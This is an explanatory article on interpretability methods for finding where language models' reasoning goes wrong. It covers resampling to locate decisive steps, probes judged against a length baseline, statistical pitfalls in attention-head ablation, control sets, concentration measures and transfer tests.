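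Using a language model to find the faulty step adds a bias. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to check the solutions. The models found the exact step in 26% of the faulty solutions when they weren't given the right answer and in 38% when they were. But with the answer, they also put the error too late more often, in 35% of cases rather than 21%. When the researchers then presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the models accepted the solution in 98 of 177 cases where they had previously found the exact step.

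### Finding the decisive step by trying again

A better test of which step decided the answer is to let the model continue many times from each point in its reasoning. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define the step this way:

V(t) = probability that a new continuation from the end of step t reaches the right answer

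V*(t) = the highest V at step t or at any later step of the same attempt

decisive step = the first t at which V*(t) is 0.1 or less

They estimate V(t) from 4 to 16 continuations at each point they test. These invented numbers show why the definition looks ahead:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 60% | 50% | 5% | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| V* | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 3% | 0% |

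Step 2 appears to cause the failure, but in step 3 the model identifies its mistake and the chance of success returns to 40%. Step 4 is therefore the decisive step, though it need not contain a false statement.

Some failures have no decisive step. If V* is already at or below 0.1 before the model writes anything, the model almost never solves the problem, so there is no later step at which it lost a realistic chance of solving it. This was the most common kind of failure when Subhnil and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. In other failed attempts, V* stayed above 0.1 to the end, so the model could still have succeeded from the last point tested.

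The method has two weaknesses. It counts a continuation as a success if its answer is right, even if its argument is invalid, and its labels are noisy when there are few continuations. The researchers labelled 815 failed attempts twice, once with fewer continuations and once with more. With fewer, all 815 were labelled as having a decisive step, but with more, 84 of them were placed in a different category of failure.

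### A probe that loses to a ruler

Running many continuations takes a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tested whether a probe could find the decisive step from the model's internal states. They compared the probe with a rule that uses only the number of steps in the attempt. Decisive steps tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model, so the rule always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length.

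A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the decisive step. On 2,289 failed attempts from new problems, the probe was correct 46.3% of the time and the length rule 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. A different probe, tested on the larger model, scored 42.9% against 50.3% for the rule.

Without the length rule for comparison, 46% might have looked like good evidence that the network's states encode where it went wrong. The states do contain at least a little information about this beyond length, since averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups. They may contain more that the noisy labels obscured, because for about half of the attempts, the state that the team used for the final step came from an earlier step.

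### What a list of mistakes can't tell

The content of the wrong step can suggest a cause but can't identify the component responsible. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models tasks that require tracking an exact state, including puzzles in which the model reorders a list by swapping adjacent elements. They sorted 2,847 failed attempts by type of mistake. The largest group, 35%, had elements in the wrong positions. They attribute this to attention spreading too thinly over a long chain of reasoning.

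In one example, the model has to swap the second and third numbers in the list 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. The right result is 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but the model writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. A head may have fetched the 2 instead of the 3, an MLP layer may have computed the wrong destination for the 3, or the model may have made the right swap and then also swapped the third and fourth numbers. Each of these errors would produce the same output. The label "transposition" may also overstate what went wrong, because once the model had written 2 in third place, 3 was the only sensible number left for fourth.

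Guo, Wu and Yiu also measured attention directly in five open models. The more evenly a model spread its attention, the less accurate it was, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But they acknowledge that attention spread and accuracy both change as the reasoning gets longer, which could produce the correlation without either causing the other. They calculate that the measured spreading of attention would explain only about 11% of the growth in errors per step. They attribute the rest to a decline in attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately.

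Misplaced elements also made up a smaller share of failures in the hardest puzzles (31%) than in the easiest (42%). This doesn't refute the attention explanation, since failures of every type became more common. To show that attention caused the mistake, the researchers would have to move a head's attention to the right number just before the error and see whether the model then writes that number.

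### The best of 784 heads

A search for the responsible head usually scores every head and reports the best. If none of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads had any real effect on an error, and each score were a random draw from a normal distribution, the highest score would still be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A score that high would be good evidence for a head chosen in advance, because it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries, but it is the expected result for a head chosen because it scored highest of 784.

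When few cases are tested, a head with no real effect can seem to have a large one. Suppose that removing such a head changes the right token's probability by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across cases. The average over ten cases then has a standard deviation of 0.2/√10, or 0.063. If all 784 heads are like this, removing the best one will seem to raise the probability by about 3.2 × 0.063 = 0.2, though its expected effect on new cases is zero. The 3.2 is only a rough guide to the size of the problem, not a threshold for accepting a result, because real heads overlap in what they do and their scores rarely follow a normal distribution.

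The remedy is to choose the head on one set of cases and measure its effect on another. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this with a copying task in GPT-2 Small. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to write the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose five of the model's 144 heads and another 100 to test them. On the new examples, removing one of the five lowered the right word's natural-log probability by 0.412 on average, making the word about a third less likely.

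*ObserverBench* (2026) uses a stricter test. It ranked all 784 heads of a model by how much they attended to the right item, removed each of the top 32 on a separate set of prompts, and picked eight. It fixed that selection before testing it on 256 new prompts, and matched each selected head with a control head from the same layer that shared its keys and values. Removing the selected heads lowered the margin for the right answer much more than removing the controls did.

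### What to compare a head with

Huang compared the five chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. The average drop was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the same-layer sets. None of the 2,000 sets produced as large a drop as the chosen five.

A single random set of heads isn't enough for comparison. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a method for finding the heads behind social bias. The models had to say which of two social groups was, for example, more trustworthy, and choosing either group counted as unfair. Qwen2.5-7B gave unfair answers 76% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 71%. After random heads were removed, the rate ranged from 64% to 100%, depending on which heads were drawn. A researcher who tried only one random set could therefore have reached very different conclusions about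 the selected heads, depending on the draw.

Testing on unrelated tasks shows whether a head matters for this step in particular. Removing Huang's five heads also made correct answers to addition problems less likely. The damage to copying was greater by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least that large. In a larger run of 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. So the heads affect copying, but Huang could not show that their effect is specific to copying.

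GPT-2 Small got none of the additions right even before the heads were removed. If Huang had counted correct answers, removing the heads would have seemed not to harm arithmetic, and they would have looked specific to copying.

Before any of these comparisons, the code must remove the intended component. The software that Huang first examined set part of the attention output to zero after the model had already mixed the heads together, so it removed part of every head. Its scores barely correlated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. In one of Alam's early runs, the code silently failed to remove anything, and the result looked just like a real absence of effect. Alam then checked before each run that the removal changed the model's output.

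Removing heads can also damage the model in ways that look like improvement. In one of Alam's tests on Llama, the share of unfair answers fell by about 13 percentage points, but 31% of the answers became impossible to classify. Someone repairing wrong names or numbers should therefore count right answers, other wrong answers and nonsense separately.

### How concentrated a failure is

These tests show that a component affects a step. To show that it causes the errors a model makes on its own, researchers need to start with natural errors and ask how many of them the component accounts for. A simple measure compares the best head with the best group of k heads, and both with random sets of the same size:

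concentration = (B₁ − R₁) / (Bₖ − Rₖ)

B₁ is the share of errors repaired by correcting the best head, and Bₖ is the share repaired by correcting the best k heads together. R₁ and Rₖ are the average shares repaired by correcting one random head and k random heads from the same layers. The researcher uses one set of errors to choose the heads and a separate set to calculate all four shares. A concentration near 1 means one head repairs about as much as the whole group. If each head adds an equal share of the repairs, the concentration is about 1/k.

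The numbers in this table are invented. They assume 200 new errors and k = 10.

| | Narrow failure | Diffuse failure | Near tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | 70% | 6% | 45% |
| One random head | 4% | 4% | 40% |
| Best ten heads together | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| Ten random heads together | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| Concentration | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

In the narrow failure, correcting nine more heads adds little. After subtracting the repairs made by random heads, the best head alone achieves (70 − 4)/(78 − 10) = 0.97 of the repair achieved by all ten. In the diffuse failure, the best head repairs 12 errors and a random head repairs 8, so there is little reason to single out the best head. Correcting ten heads together repairs more errors, but most remain, and finding out whether heads can explain them at all would require correcting larger groups.

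The last column shows why all four shares should be reported along with the ratio. The right and wrong answers were so close that almost any change switched which one the model gave. The best head beats a random one by only 5 points, not much more than the sampling error of a share measured on 200 cases (about 3.5 points). Yet the concentration is 0.71, because the group's advantage is small too.

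Many narrow failures together can also produce a low concentration. Suppose ten different heads each cause a tenth of the errors. Correcting the best one repairs about 10% of the errors, while correcting all ten repairs nearly all of them, so the concentration is about 0.1, as in a diffuse failure, even though each error has a single cause. To detect this, one can correct the ten heads one at a time and count the errors that at least one of them repairs. The baseline should be ten random heads, also corrected one at a time, because ten attempts will repair more errors by luck than one will.

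The concentration can also be close to 1 when several heads can each repair most of the errors. If the second-best head alone repairs 68% of them and the third-best 65%, the experiment hasn't singled out one head. The researcher should report the repair rates of these other heads.

To test whether a lookup failed, the correction should move the head's attention to the right item, at the position where the error occurs, and let the head copy whatever is there. If the right answer then appears, the head was reading from the wrong place, though possibly because it had received a bad query. Copying the head's output from a run that the model got right is too broad a correction, because a late head's output may already contain the answer and so repair nearly every error.

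### Right answers and independent cases

The same correction should not make right answers wrong. Suppose a model makes an error at 5% of steps. A correction that fixes 70% of these errors but spoils 5% of the right steps gains 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and loses 4.75, so it makes the model worse. The correction may still act on a cause of the errors, but it may also just push the model towards one kind of answer, as happened with plus and minus signs. The right answers used for this check should have margins about as small as those of the errors, because most disturbances don't change answers with large margins.

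The number of independent cases is often smaller than it looks. A thousand repeats of one deterministic prompt count as one case. Errors within one attempt aren't independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu found an error at 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step, and at 8.9% of steps that followed a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each question, so they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole questions and keeping each question's solutions together.

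A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n cases come in groups of m, and cases in the same group have a correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 200 errors come from 20 prompt templates, ten from each, and errors from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 200/5.5, or about 36. A repair rate of 70% would then have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 6 if the errors were independent.

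Differences between prompts can also be mistaken for differences between right and wrong answers. The heads that Alam examined seemed at first to respond to the length of the answer, with a correlation of −0.76 across four kinds of prompt. Within each kind, the correlation ranged from −0.68 to +0.22, and for the shortest answers it was almost zero. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the heads' score. If a model makes most of its errors in one format, a head that only responds to that format will look like their cause. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same format avoids this problem.

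It also helps to choose the heads, the correction and the pass mark before looking at the new cases, as Agarwal and colleagues did for sign errors.

### Carrying a computation to another prompt

Even a head that passes all these tests may matter only for the kind of prompt on which researchers found it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, proposes a strict test of what a head contributes. It requires four kinds of evidence:

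1. Removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
2. A probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
3. After the removal, putting the head's normal output back repairs the damage.
4. Moving the output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the computation from the first prompt.

Quirke applied the test to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of right answers about clock times by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 in any other kind of task. Head 0 of layer 0 was the most important of the five. Restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% at the answer positions.

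Quirke then took the output from a prompt that asked the model to add times and put it into a prompt that asked for a subtraction. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209, which on its own would have suggested that the output carried the instruction to add. But an output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the transplant had moved general features of the prompt, not the operation.

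None of the heads tested passed all four parts. Quirke ran the transfer test with full controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and doesn't claim the failures prove that no such head exists, partly because the method may be unable to detect a transfer. When Quirke added a direction known to carry a task in a prompt that left the task open, the share of right answers rose from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect in a prompt with an explicit instruction to do something else. The attention heads were tested under this harder condition, because the prompts they were moved into also had explicit instructions.

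A related experiment on two-part sums shows how to report a null result. In 32 trials, adding the direction for the other operation never made Qwen give that operation's answer. Quirke reports a 95% upper limit of 10.9% on the rate at which it would. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer, but a rate of 5% would easily have gone unnoticed.

The transfer requirement is not quite suited to tracing errors. A head that copies "green" from the wrong line causes an error, but its output is a colour, so there is no computation to move, and the head could fail the requirement and still be responsible. The requirement suits claims about pointers better. If a wrong answer came from a head that carried "third person mentioned", moving its output into another story should make the model name what belongs to the third person there. For other errors, researchers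 can test generality by repeating the repair with new wording, longer lists and other tasks that need the same lookup, or by predicting failures nobody has yet observed, as Tang and colleagues did with boxes.

### Whether the demands are too strict

Others have proposed similar standards. Huang ranks claims on five levels, from lowest to highest: correlation, readable information, an effect of intervening, a specific causal contribution, and a role in a mechanism. Huang places the five copying heads on the third level. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) would let researchers choose their tests but have them state the assumptions behind their conclusions. It examines ten well-known studies on that basis. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to agree on guidelines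 and to keep reviewing studies after publication. They point to two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a network.

The main objection to strict tests is that the field is too young for them. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that new sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. People discovered cells long before anyone counted white blood cells to study cancer. Requiring 200 independent errors and a thousand control sets before anyone may report a suspicious head would suppress many useful leads. It would also favour errors that are easy to produce in bulk.

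These checks can take little computing time, at least for small models. Huang's experiment on GPT-2 Small took just over three minutes on a laptop processor. The control sets required no extra runs of the model, because Huang built them from the effects already measured for each head. Removing groups of heads together takes more computing, and larger models take much more. But testing a chosen head on new cases needs only those cases and one more set of runs.

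The objection is also about what researchers may look for, while the tests are about what they may conclude. Researchers can usefully report, without any controls, that removing head 14 of layer 13 made the right name more likely in ten cases. But they need nearly all of the controls to claim that this head fetched the wrong name.
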